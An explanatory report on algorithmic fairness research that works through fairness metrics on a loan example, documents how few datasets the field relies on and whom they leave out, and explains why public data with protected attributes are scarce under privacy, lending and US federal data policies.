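# The scarcity of public datasets for fairness research and the context dependence of fairness metrics

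## Fairness datasets and fairness metrics

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether software used in decisions about people, such as loans, hiring, pretrial release and medical care, treats some groups worse than others. Most of the work is statistical. A researcher runs a predictive model on records of past cases and compares the results for different groups, such as women and men. The comparison yields a number called a fairness metric. Researchers rely on these metrics to show that a model is biased or that a correction has reduced the bias.

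A dataset usable for fairness research has to identify each person's group and record how their case turned out, and few public datasets do both. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed the field's papers and found that researchers most often use Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. This raises the questions of why so few such datasets exist and what a model's apparent fairness or unfairness on one of them shows about a different bank, court or country.

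### What a fairness study needs

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists four things a fairness study needs. The first is a set of features, the facts a model may use, such as an applicant's income and past debts. The second is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, religion or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The third is a recorded outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The fourth is the model's predictions, which the researcher either produces by training a model on part of the data or takes from a system already in use.

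A fairness dataset is a dataset that researchers use to measure bias or test methods for reducing it, and it normally records at least one protected attribute. Many are tabular, with one row per person or case.

A lender cannot rule out disparities by deleting the column for race or sex. Hardt and colleagues explain that other features, taken together, often predict the missing attribute well enough for a model to reconstruct it. The disparity can therefore survive the deletion, and without the column no one can measure it.

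The recorded outcome needs just as much care, because somebody has to define what counts as "default on a loan". *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a public dataset from the US Federal Reserve in which a person counts as having performed badly after falling 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection agency account. A different cut-off would change how some borrowers are classified.

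Crime is a harder case because no dataset records who committed a crime, only who was arrested or convicted, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Arrest is therefore a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. More data does not fix a bad proxy, since the model only gets better at predicting the proxy. The chapter concludes that metrics comparing predictions with outcomes are meaningless or misleading when the outcome itself reflects discrimination.

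### The metrics, worked through on one loan example

Suppose a lender's model approves or denies loans for 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and the model approves 48 of them and 12 of the 40 who would not. In group B, 40 would repay, and the model approves 32 of them and 18 of the 60 who would not. Each group can then be divided into four counts, which are the repayers approved, the repayers denied, the non-repayers approved and the non-repayers denied.

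| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives, TP) | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 8 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives, FP) | 12 | 18 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives, TN) | 28 | 42 |

Every metric below comes from these eight numbers. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome being predicted is positive:

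base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

It is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. "Positive" is a technical term here and does not mean good. In lending, the positive outcome is usually repayment, so a false positive costs the lender money. In a model that predicts reoffending, the positive outcome is a new offence, and a false positive can lead to the jailing of a defendant who would not have reoffended.

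Two error measures do most of the work in the definitions that follow. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

This lender's true positive rate is 80% in both groups (48/60 in group A and 32/40 in group B). Its false positive rate is 30% in both groups (12/40 in group A and 18/60 in group B).

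The simplest fairness metric ignores outcomes altogether. The demographic parity difference is the difference between groups in the share who receive a positive prediction:

demographic parity difference = highest approval rate − lowest approval rate, where approval rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

The lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so the difference is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Dividing the same two rates instead of subtracting them gives the disparate impact ratio:

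disparate impact ratio = lowest approval rate / highest approval rate

The ratio here is 50/60, or about 0.83. Many papers compare this ratio with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of an open-source software library, warns that the rule is not valid outside that setting. Even in employment law, a court would want to see a causal link between the number and the alleged discrimination. A lender with a ratio of 0.83 has therefore not shown that its model is fair, or even legal.

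Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity is the requirement that groups have equal true positive rates:

TP / (TP + FN) in group A = TP / (TP + FN) in group B

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan regardless of their group. The lender meets this criterion exactly. The criterion does not limit false positives, so it is a poor choice where false positives cause the harm. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a model that picks which employees to fire, where a false positive means a good worker loses their job.

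The stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. It also goes by the names separation, error rate balance and disparate mistreatment, which makes the literature harder to search than it should be. To get a single number, researchers usually report the larger of the two gaps:

equalized odds difference = the larger of (gap in true positive rate, gap in false positive rate)

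For this lender both gaps are zero, so the equalized odds difference is zero too.

Predictive parity starts from the prediction and looks forward to the outcome. It is the requirement that a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it for risk scores in criminal justice:

TP / (TP + FP) in group A = TP / (TP + FP) in group B

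The lender clearly fails this criterion. In group A, 48 of its 60 approvals (80%) turn out well, compared with 32 of 50 (64%) in group B.

The same model is perfectly fair by equalized odds, has somewhat unequal approval rates, and misses predictive parity by 16 points. Chouldechova proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect model with equal error rates cannot also satisfy predictive parity.

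Fairness software can also give conflicting results. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports the cut-offs in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which labels a difference between −0.1 and 0.1, or a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, as fair. By those cut-offs, the lender passes on the disparate impact ratio and error rates, is exactly on the boundary for approval rates, and fails on the share of approvals that go wrong, at 36% against 20%. Majumder and colleagues computed 30 metrics on seven real datasets and found that such conflicts are common. They also reviewed 60 recent papers and found that only 13 used more than five metrics. The conclusion of a paper that reports only one or two may depend on which metrics were chosen.

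If the lender's model were perfect, it would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Both groups would have error rates of zero, but the demographic parity difference would double to 0.20 and the disparate impact ratio would drop to 0.67, well under four-fifths. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, since it forbids a prediction that matches what happens. They add that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each.

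Demographic parity can still be reasonably defended. According to Fairlearn's documentation, it makes sense if we assume either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately represent an unjust one. If group B repays less often because lenders have long charged it higher interest, equal approval rates might be a sensible goal. But the eight counts can't show whether this is why group B repays less often. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so no metric built only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can tell them apart.

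The example also leaves out two practical difficulties. First, it assumes a known number of refused applicants who would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out. From its own records, a lender could compute approval rates and the share of approved applicants who repaid, but not the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Second, group B has only 40 repayers, so its 80% true positive rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A dataset this small could easily show a gap that does not exist or miss a real one.

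### Three kinds of fairness intervention

A fairness intervention is a change made to reduce a measured disparity, and researchers sort interventions by when they happen. Pre-processing changes the training data before training, for example by giving more weight to some combinations of group and outcome than to others. In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by adding a fairness constraint to the model's objective. Post-processing changes the decisions drawn from a trained model without changing the model, as Hardt and colleagues do when they set a separate score threshold for each group.

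These methods generally need the protected attribute in the training data, and group-specific thresholds also need it whenever the lender makes a decision. A shortage of data with protected attributes therefore makes bias harder to correct as well as to measure.

An intervention also targets a particular metric and can make others worse. Suppose the lender equalizes its approval rates by approving ten more people from group B, two of whom would repay and eight of whom would not. The demographic parity difference falls to zero, but the false positive rate in group B rises from 30% to 43%. This raises the equalized odds difference from zero to 13 points, and the gap in predictive parity widens from 16 points to 23. A paper that reported only the demographic parity difference would show the improvement and omit the harm to the other two metrics.

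### Benchmark or evidence

Researchers use fairness datasets for two quite different purposes. They use them as benchmarks, to compare how well several methods do on the same data, and as evidence about real institutions, for example to examine whether a particular court's risk scores treat Black and white defendants differently.

A dataset used for benchmarking does not have to represent anything accurately. *Datasets* argues that real and well-known data are attractive because they reassure readers that the researcher neither invented the data to suit the algorithm nor searched for a dataset on which it happened to work. Fabris and colleagues find much the same merit in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which come from real human processes, record protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups. The difference in base rates makes fairness metrics diverge, as in the loan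 example, and so gives an intervention something to correct.

The chapter's best evidence that benchmarks work at all comes from image recognition. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new sets differed only slightly from the originals, but every model scored lower on them, by an amount equal to about five years of progress in the field. The models that had done better on the old images still did better on the new ones.

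A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. External validity is the degree to which a result found on one dataset holds on others. In Recht's experiment, the rankings had external validity, but the accuracy figures had little. Because the experiment measured accuracy on photographs, it gives no direct reason to think that rankings of fairness interventions are as stable, and their stability needs to be tested separately.

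Substantive claims generalize less well, because a fairness metric describes particular groups of people. *Datasets* uses the example of Adult, which consists of US census records and the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000. The chapter argues that using Adult to compare two learning algorithms is acceptable, because the result should not depend much on who the people are. The same reasoning doesn't apply to measuring how a model's accuracy varies by race, because the gap could be different with another prediction task, another sample, or data from another time or place.

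Published papers tend not to separate testing a method on a dataset from drawing conclusions about the real world. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) find in *It's COMPASlicated* that papers often use criminal justice data to demonstrate a method's good performance without accounting for how that system works, and that the data can support only limited claims about real-world outcomes. An intervention that halves the equalized odds difference on COMPAS, which covers defendants in one Florida county, may not do the same for defendants in another county. Its effect there depends on who gets arrested, how judges use the scores, and what counts as reoffending in the local records.

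## How few datasets the research uses, and whom they leave out

A result from one Florida county is more of a worry because researchers do not usually repeat it on other data. Several groups have counted which datasets fairness papers use, and all found that much the same few are used most often.

### Counting the datasets

The broadest count comes from a survey by Fabris and colleagues. They collected papers from seven major conferences between 2014 and June 2021, added papers from more than twenty workshops, and kept those with "fair", "bias", "parity" or a similar word in the title. They then removed papers that used these words in another sense, such as work on sampling bias unrelated to protected groups, which left 558. In these papers they found 226 datasets that researchers had either used to train or test an algorithm or audited directly.

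Only nine of the 226 datasets appear in ten or more papers. Adult leads with 118 papers, followed by COMPAS with 81, German Credit with 35, Communities and Crime with 26, Bank Marketing with 19, Law School with 17, the face dataset CelebA with 16, the film ratings collection MovieLens with 14 and Credit Card Default with 11. The next most popular is a simulated dataset with seven uses. Alternatives exist, on subjects from kidney exchanges to taxi fares, but more than 100 of the datasets appear in only one paper each. Some of these are private, so other teams could not have used them.

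*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys a narrower literature, the papers on fairness interventions, which rely much more heavily on a few datasets. Of 324 papers with experiments, 77% use Adult, 51% use COMPAS and 30% use German Credit. Fabris and colleagues found Adult in only 21% of papers (118 of 558), but their count includes work on images, language and search results, for which a table of census records is no use. The 77% figure is more relevant for judging how widely researchers have tested the interventions.

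The same survey found that papers most often use two datasets. The average is 2.7, and nine papers in ten use four or fewer. The papers report two fairness metrics on average, and 45% report only one. As the loan example showed, an intervention can improve one metric while making others worse. Evaluating a method on Adult and COMPAS with a single metric is therefore a fairly easy test.

These counts show how much work would need rechecking if Adult turned out to be unsuitable, but they don't show that the popular datasets do any harm. Some concentration is normal for a working benchmark, because researchers can only compare two methods directly by running them on the same data. The counts also don't distinguish papers that rest their whole argument on Adult from those that include it as one check among several.

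### How three datasets became the standard

Fabris and colleagues think the three most used datasets probably became popular because of early, famous uses. They point to two founding papers of the field, from 2008 and 2009, and to the 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica. Once the datasets were well known, researchers had a reason to test new methods on them, because readers could compare the results with earlier ones. Each new paper added results for comparison, which made that reason slightly stronger.

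This is an inference from the history, as the survey did not ask researchers why they chose their data. But some published papers show signs of the process. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports criticisms of both Adult and COMPAS, but still advises new papers to consider at least these two so that readers can easily compare them with existing work. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether the data behind a decision describe a person accurately, picks German Credit partly because Fabris and colleagues ranked it third, with 35 uses. They published that ranking alongside a list of the dataset's faults. *Representation Fidelity* discusses some of those faults and argues that they matter less for its purpose. It also gives a better reason than popularity, which is that German Credit has one realistic task and a manageable number of clearly coded features.

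Another explanation for the narrow choice is that other datasets are less convenient to use. In *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, Hirzel and Feffer (2023) point to the difficulty of finding and downloading them, and of working out which column holds the protected attribute and which outcome counts as favourable. They wrote software that fetches 20 datasets with this information attached. Researchers do lose track of what is available. Fabris and colleagues give the example of BUPT Faces, whose creators presented it as the second face dataset with race labels when at least four others already had them.

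The two explanations suggest different remedies. If researchers mainly lack convenient access, better software should lead them to use more datasets. But researchers who mainly want to compare their results with older ones will keep using the Adult dataset, however easy the alternatives become to use.

### Which protected attributes are missing

The popular datasets also limit which kinds of discrimination researchers can study. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) selected 142 papers from the earlier survey that classify people using tabular data. These papers contain 280 experiments on 36 datasets, counting each paper's use of a dataset as one experiment.

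Simson and colleagues used eight legal sources to list the attributes that the datasets ought to include. Six are international human rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African, Arab and European Union charters. The other two are US fair lending law and EU fair hiring law. The researchers sorted the attributes into seven categories and checked which ones the datasets record and which the experiments use.

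All eight sources protect religion, and none of the 36 datasets records it. Five of the eight protect disability. Three datasets contain something about disability or health, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. (The figures on use come from the 233 experiments in which Simson and colleagues could work out, or at least reasonably guess, what the researchers had treated as protected.)

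The datasets record wealth and social background fairly often, but researchers mostly ignore this information. In Adult, income is what the model predicts, and in credit scoring, a person's finances are usually an ordinary input. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth as earned, which makes it seem a less obvious ground for a discrimination complaint. New data collection could therefore help with religion, but to study wealth, researchers would mainly have to use columns they already have.

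Simson and colleagues argue that measuring ethnic discrimination does not account for religious discrimination, even though many religious groups have strong ethnic roots, because the two can add to each other. They also point out that the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. A dataset with the usual American race column would put an Arab Muslim and a white Christian in the same group, and no fairness metric computed from that column could show a difference in how a lender treats them.

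The gap is specific to data about decisions such as loans and jobs. Simson and colleagues note that researchers have studied bias against Muslims in language models, where they can write test sentences that mention religion and don't need personal records.

### Groups that researchers remove

Even when a dataset records a protected attribute, researchers often drop or merge the smaller groups before the analysis starts. COMPAS sorts defendants into six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that use the dataset, 59 of which gave enough detail to show how the researchers had handled race. The researchers discarded some groups in 38 of these papers, merged groups in 20, and kept all six in one. In 53 of the 59 papers, only two groups remained, most often Black and white defendants. Only the paper that kept all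 six categories retained Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

How researchers handle the smaller racial groups changes what the metric measures. Discarding those groups leaves a comparison between Black and white defendants, while merging them may mean comparing Black defendants with everybody else. Researchers might report either result as an "equalized odds difference for race on COMPAS", so two numbers with that label may not be comparable.

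Dropping or merging groups also tends to make a model look fairer. Suppose the lender in the earlier example had a third group, C, with ten applicants, and approved three of them. The approval rates would be 60% in group A, 50% in group B and 30% in group C, which gives a demographic parity difference of 30 percentage points. If the researcher drops group C, the difference falls to 10 points. If the researcher merges group C with group B, the combined approval rate is 53 out of 110, or 48%, and the difference is 12 points. The lender's decisions are the same in all three cases. For any fixed set of decisions, dropping or merging groups can shrink the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates but never widen it.

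Small groups do pose a statistical problem, though. Three approvals out of ten has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way, so the low rate in group C could easily be due to chance. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups are unstable and that there is no easy way around this, but they recommend keeping the groups and reporting the uncertainty. They suspect that researchers often drop groups for convenience, because many fairness methods are simpler to apply and compare when there are only two. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and few of the papers explain the choice.

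### Where the people in the data live

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for research subjects from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, who make up a large share of study participants despite being a small share of humanity. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined how far the same is true at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for fairness research. Of the 416 papers it reviewed from 2018 to 2022, it analysed the 128 that used data about people whose country could be identified.

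In 84% of those papers, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. Only 7% relied entirely on people from outside the West, although less than 12% of the world's population lives in Western countries. The definition of "Western" comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington and leaves out Japan, South Korea and Chile, so the 84% figure could only stay the same or rise if the count covered rich democracies instead.

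Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans make up 93.6% of all participants, but they deliberately counted a dataset again each time a paper reused it, to show the weight of the most popular datasets. German Credit, for example, describes 1,000 people and appears in 13 papers, so it contributes 13,000 participants. The 93.6% figure therefore reflects how often researchers reuse American data, and is a poor measure of how many different Americans they have studied.

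Much of the pattern comes from researchers reusing the same datasets. Seventy per cent of the 128 papers used only existing datasets, and Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were again the most common. Germany has the second-highest number of papers, 20, largely because of German Credit.

Septiandri and colleagues conclude that researchers who collected their own data, through interviews or surveys, added some diversity, but their statistics support this only weakly. The self-collected data were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 35 papers relied on such data alone, which is too few to rule out a real difference. Still, the result doesn't show that collecting new data instead of reusing a dataset like Adult leads researchers to study people in other parts of the world.

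Newer collections are still mostly American. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets for fairness research and report that nearly 60% come from the United States. They list each version of a dataset separately, which affects the share. All four German entries, for example, are versions of German Credit. Grouping the versions together leaves 19 sources of real data, ten of them American. Apart from one dataset with participants from around the world, the collection has nothing from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

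No face dataset dominates the field as Adult does. Fabris and colleagues found more than ten in use, and the most popular, CelebA, appeared in 16 papers. Researchers using these datasets usually consider a classifier fair if it is about equally accurate for different groups, and they pay little attention to who would benefit or suffer from its use. The countries represented in face datasets are hard to count. Septiandri and colleagues had to leave out papers on FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild because these datasets include people from several countries but do not specify which ones.

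### Usage since 2021

The count by Fabris and colleagues stops in June 2021, and there is less evidence for later years. In a 2024 paper, Simson and colleagues checked whether the earlier findings still held by looking at 2023 papers with "fair" in the title from FAccT and the International Conference on Machine Learning. Adult was still the most common dataset, with 13 uses. Folktables, a 2021 software package that provides newer data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, was second with 10. COMPAS had eight uses and German Credit four.

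Adult, COMPAS and German Credit together accounted for 39% of dataset uses in the 2023 check, compared with 64% of the 280 earlier experiments. Some of this drop probably comes from the sampling, because the 2023 check included all kinds of data and tasks, while the earlier figure covers only classifying tabular data. The 2023 check also counted only 64 uses.

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) gives a more recent count for the software engineering branch of the field. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched a database of academic papers in August 2024, updated the search in September 2025, and selected 95 studies. Adult appears in 48, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27. Folktables is not among the nine datasets they list, the last of which appears in five studies. But the studies go back to about 2017, so many predate Folktables,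 and the totals reflect the field's whole history more than researchers' choices in 2025.

| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues: 558 papers, 2014 to June 2021 | *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*: 324 papers | Simson and colleagues: 64 dataset uses in 2023 | Nepomuceno and Petrillo: 95 software engineering studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 249 | 13 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 166 | 8 | 30 |
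| German Credit | 35 | 97 | 4 | 37 |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 38 | 3 | 27 |
| Newer US census data | not yet published | 3 | 10 | not listed |

Some researchers still relied on the old datasets in 2026, though a few examples are not enough to tell how common this is. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, test a new training method only on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, which they call "state-of-the-art fairness datasets". *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same four. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its main experiments on Adult and COMPAS and puts two other datasets in an appendix.

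The number of experiments in a paper can make its evidence look broader than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluates methods on six tasks, but these come from pairing each of three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and one on credit) with two protected attributes. Researchers who study two attributes together, such as race and sex, have even fewer datasets to choose from. *FairRF* (2026) uses five datasets for most of its experiments, including a US medical survey, but its experiment on two attributes together uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit because they offer two protected attributes.

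Popoola and Sheppard's results show the limits of testing on so few datasets. They tested whether models with similar error rates across groups also give each feature similar weight when the comparison group changes. On German Credit, the two kinds of fairness were moderately correlated, at 0.38. On Adult the correlation was almost exactly zero, and on COMPAS it was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The results vary by dataset, but four datasets are too few to show which result is typical or why they differ.

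Researchers who use the newer census data often add it to the old datasets instead of replacing them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses Folktables alongside Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) tests a method for generating fairer artificial data on six datasets, two of them newer census data for Utah and Alabama. It selected these states by ranking the candidates on the gap between groups in the share with a positive outcome, so there is no reason to assume they represent the rest of the country. Folktables draws on the American Community Survey, which covers only the United States, so switching from Adult to Folktables gives researchers more recent data about the same country.

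## Why public data with protected attributes are scarce

Folktables exists because the US government surveys residents and publishes their answers. The answers cover race, sex and income, but not whether a bank refused someone a loan or an employer turned them down. To study those decisions, researchers need records from the banks and employers. Many of them never ask about protected attributes, and few publish their records.

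### Privacy law and lending law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories as race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data that identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can check its loan decisions for a gender gap more easily than for a racial one. The bank could ask customers for explicit consent, which is one of the exceptions, but those who agree to state their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse.

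The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for the providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that develop software for hiring or credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this provision with Article 4a in July 2026. Article 4a extends the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting a public service.

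An organization that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work, and record why. It must limit re-use, pseudonymize the data and control who sees them. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review (2026), the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing be allowed only where strictly necessary. The adopted text keeps that requirement.

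The ban on outside access and the duty to delete make the exception nearly useless for building public datasets. A bank could use the exception to measure a racial gap in its approvals and publish its size, but could not give the underlying records to a university. The 2026 amendment also does not require the organizations it added to look for bias. It may lead to more internal audits, but outside researchers will not be able to repeat them on the same data.

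American lending law is a clearer test of how legal rules affect the supply of data, because it treats home loans and most other credit in opposite ways. For most credit, a lender may not ask an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024). The exceptions include monitoring required by another rule and tests that a lender runs on itself. For home loans, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US banking regulators, published records for 2025 from 4,782 institutions, and anyone can download them.

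As a result, the United States has a huge public record of mortgage decisions by race and nothing comparable for credit cards or car loans, even though the same banks often offer all three. But a reporting law yields data only on the attributes it names. Simson and colleagues point out that HMDA and many censuses do not cover religion, and that the Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what employers can ask about disability.

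### What companies collect and why they keep it

Companies often hold less data than the law would let them. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 people at 26 organizations who worked on algorithmic bias or knew the rules on demographic data. Thirty-four worked at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% were in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age. Few interviewees outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. A product manager at a social media company said people ask "Where's race?" after every assessment.

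The interviewees said that GDPR shaped company policy even though most of them worked in the United States, and that privacy teams often turned down requests for new data as unnecessary. Lawyers worried that finding a disparity without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a lawsuit. One manager said their company could not ask users about race because the public would wonder why a firm "already in trouble with data" wanted to know. Teams also had to justify bias testing by its effect on business targets, and sometimes dropped the work when they could not.

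A participant from finance described how these pressures combine. Federal law allowed their institution to survey customers about demographics, but very few customers answered. Getting more answers could have increased the institution's liability, so it used the few responses it had only to check race data it had compiled or inferred from other sources.

Even when a company has data on protected attributes, the people who build its models may not see them. In the financial firms that Andrus and colleagues studied, a compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it looked discriminatory. One interviewee thought engineers were kept from the data partly to stop them from gaming the test. Without the data, the engineers also couldn't see what was wrong with their models. Outside auditors and software suppliers often had to work without any of the data, and some used public datasets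 from a similar field instead. The shortage of public data therefore affects commercial audits as well as academic papers.

The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the study can't show how common each obstacle is. Only four interviewees held legal or policy roles, and much of the evidence about lawyers' motives comes from the lawyers' colleagues. But most interviewees worked on bias, and companies without such staff are unlikely to have collected more data on protected attributes.

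A company that holds the data has little to gain from publishing them. Loan records could show competitors which customers a lender wants and how it sets prices, and many firms treat their scoring models as trade secrets. The COMPAS data became public only because a public agency used the scores. The company that sold the software kept its formula secret, but ProPublica got the scores from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request, which journalists cannot use to obtain a private bank's files.

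### Privacy and consent

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous. If a lender's file contains one Native American woman aged 62 in a small county, anyone who knows her can find her row and read her income, debts and loan decision. The risk is highest for small groups, which researchers have also studied least. The usual protection is to merge categories or make them coarser. Simson and colleagues note that researchers sometimes drop or merge small groups for this reason, although doing so can hide a disparity.

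Protecting privacy also limits what researchers can learn from the mortgage records. *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*, from the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the public files as a modified version of what lenders report. The public files give age only in ranges and leave out credit scores. Researchers can see that lenders refused Black applicants more often, but can't check whether applicants with the same credit score got the same decision.

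Photographs of faces can hardly be anonymized, and the main complaint about them has been lack of consent. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a general face recognition dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, after the *Financial Times* reported that many of them had not agreed to be in it. IBM faced similar complaints even though it had released its dataset, Diversity in Faces, to help make face recognition fairer. NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people in the dataset's roughly one million annotated Flickr photographs for permission, and some of them sued under an Illinois law on biometric data. After an owner withdraws a dataset, other researchers can repeat earlier results on it only by using copies that the owner no longer wants in circulation.

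### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even if a lender were allowed to record race and willing to publish all its data, the data would lack outcomes for the applicants it refused, as the loan example showed. Similarly, nobody can observe how a rejected job applicant would have performed, or whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

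That example shows how much information is missing. The lender approved 60 applicants from group A, of whom 48 repaid, and 50 from group B, of whom 32 repaid. It refused 40 from group A and 50 from group B. If none of those refused would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 48/88, or 55%, in group A and 32/82, or 39%, in group B. Because the share who would have repaid could differ between the groups, the lender's records are consistent with any gap from 61 points in favour of group A to 45 points in favour of group B, although the true gap in the example was zero.

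More records of the same kind would not narrow that range. The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but it would lose money on each default. In a bail court, the same experiment could put the public at risk. Researchers can sometimes compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, because the lenient judges release people whom the strict ones would have jailed. But even the most lenient judge jails some defendants, and how they would have behaved if released remains unknown.

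HMDA records whether a lender approved an application but not whether the borrower repaid. Researchers can therefore use it to calculate differences in approval rates, but not true positive rates or predictive parity. The lack of repayment data may be one reason HMDA is not among the nine datasets that appear in ten or more papers, despite its size and its race column.

### US federal data in 2025 and 2026

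Much of the existing public data comes from US federal agencies, which have recently cut back on what they collect. NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025) reported that the Census Bureau had removed gender identity questions from at least four surveys, including those on crime victims and health. The health survey's sponsor said it was complying with an executive order by President Trump. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) counted 360 federal data collections from which agencies removed at least one question or category on sexual orientation or gender identity between January 2025 and January 2026.

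Gender identity accounted for most of the removals, but at least 60 collections also dropped sexual orientation, which the order did not explicitly require. The Williams Institute found that agencies classed 83% of the changes as "non-substantive", which let them avoid formal public notice and comment. The popular fairness datasets don't record these attributes, so the cuts have little effect on existing research and mainly limit what researchers can study later.

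In lending, the larger change concerns disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. In April 2026, the CFPB amended its rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had already removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. The amendment does not alter state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

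The CFPB also cut back a planned dataset on small-business loans, which could have been a rare public source on credit outside the mortgage market. According to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*, the rule now covers roughly 280 lenders, down from about 2,500 under the 2023 version, and requires 13 data points, down from 81. Lenders will start collecting the data in 2028. The CFPB removed loan prices, the reasons for refusals and the detailed race and ethnicity categories, so researchers will be able to compare refusals across broad racial groups but won't see what reasons lenders gave or whether some groups paid more.

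Employment data may become scarcer too. On July 21, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which most private employers with 100 or more workers state the makeup of their workforce. The proposal has no effect until the rulemaking process is complete, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). The reports only count workers by job category, sex, race and ethnicity, so they can't show who applied and was turned down. They are probably more important for their indirect effect on what employers record. Andrus and colleagues found that hiring was one of the few fields in which practitioners had race data, often in the categories used on these forms. Employers who no longer have to report the categories may stop recording them.

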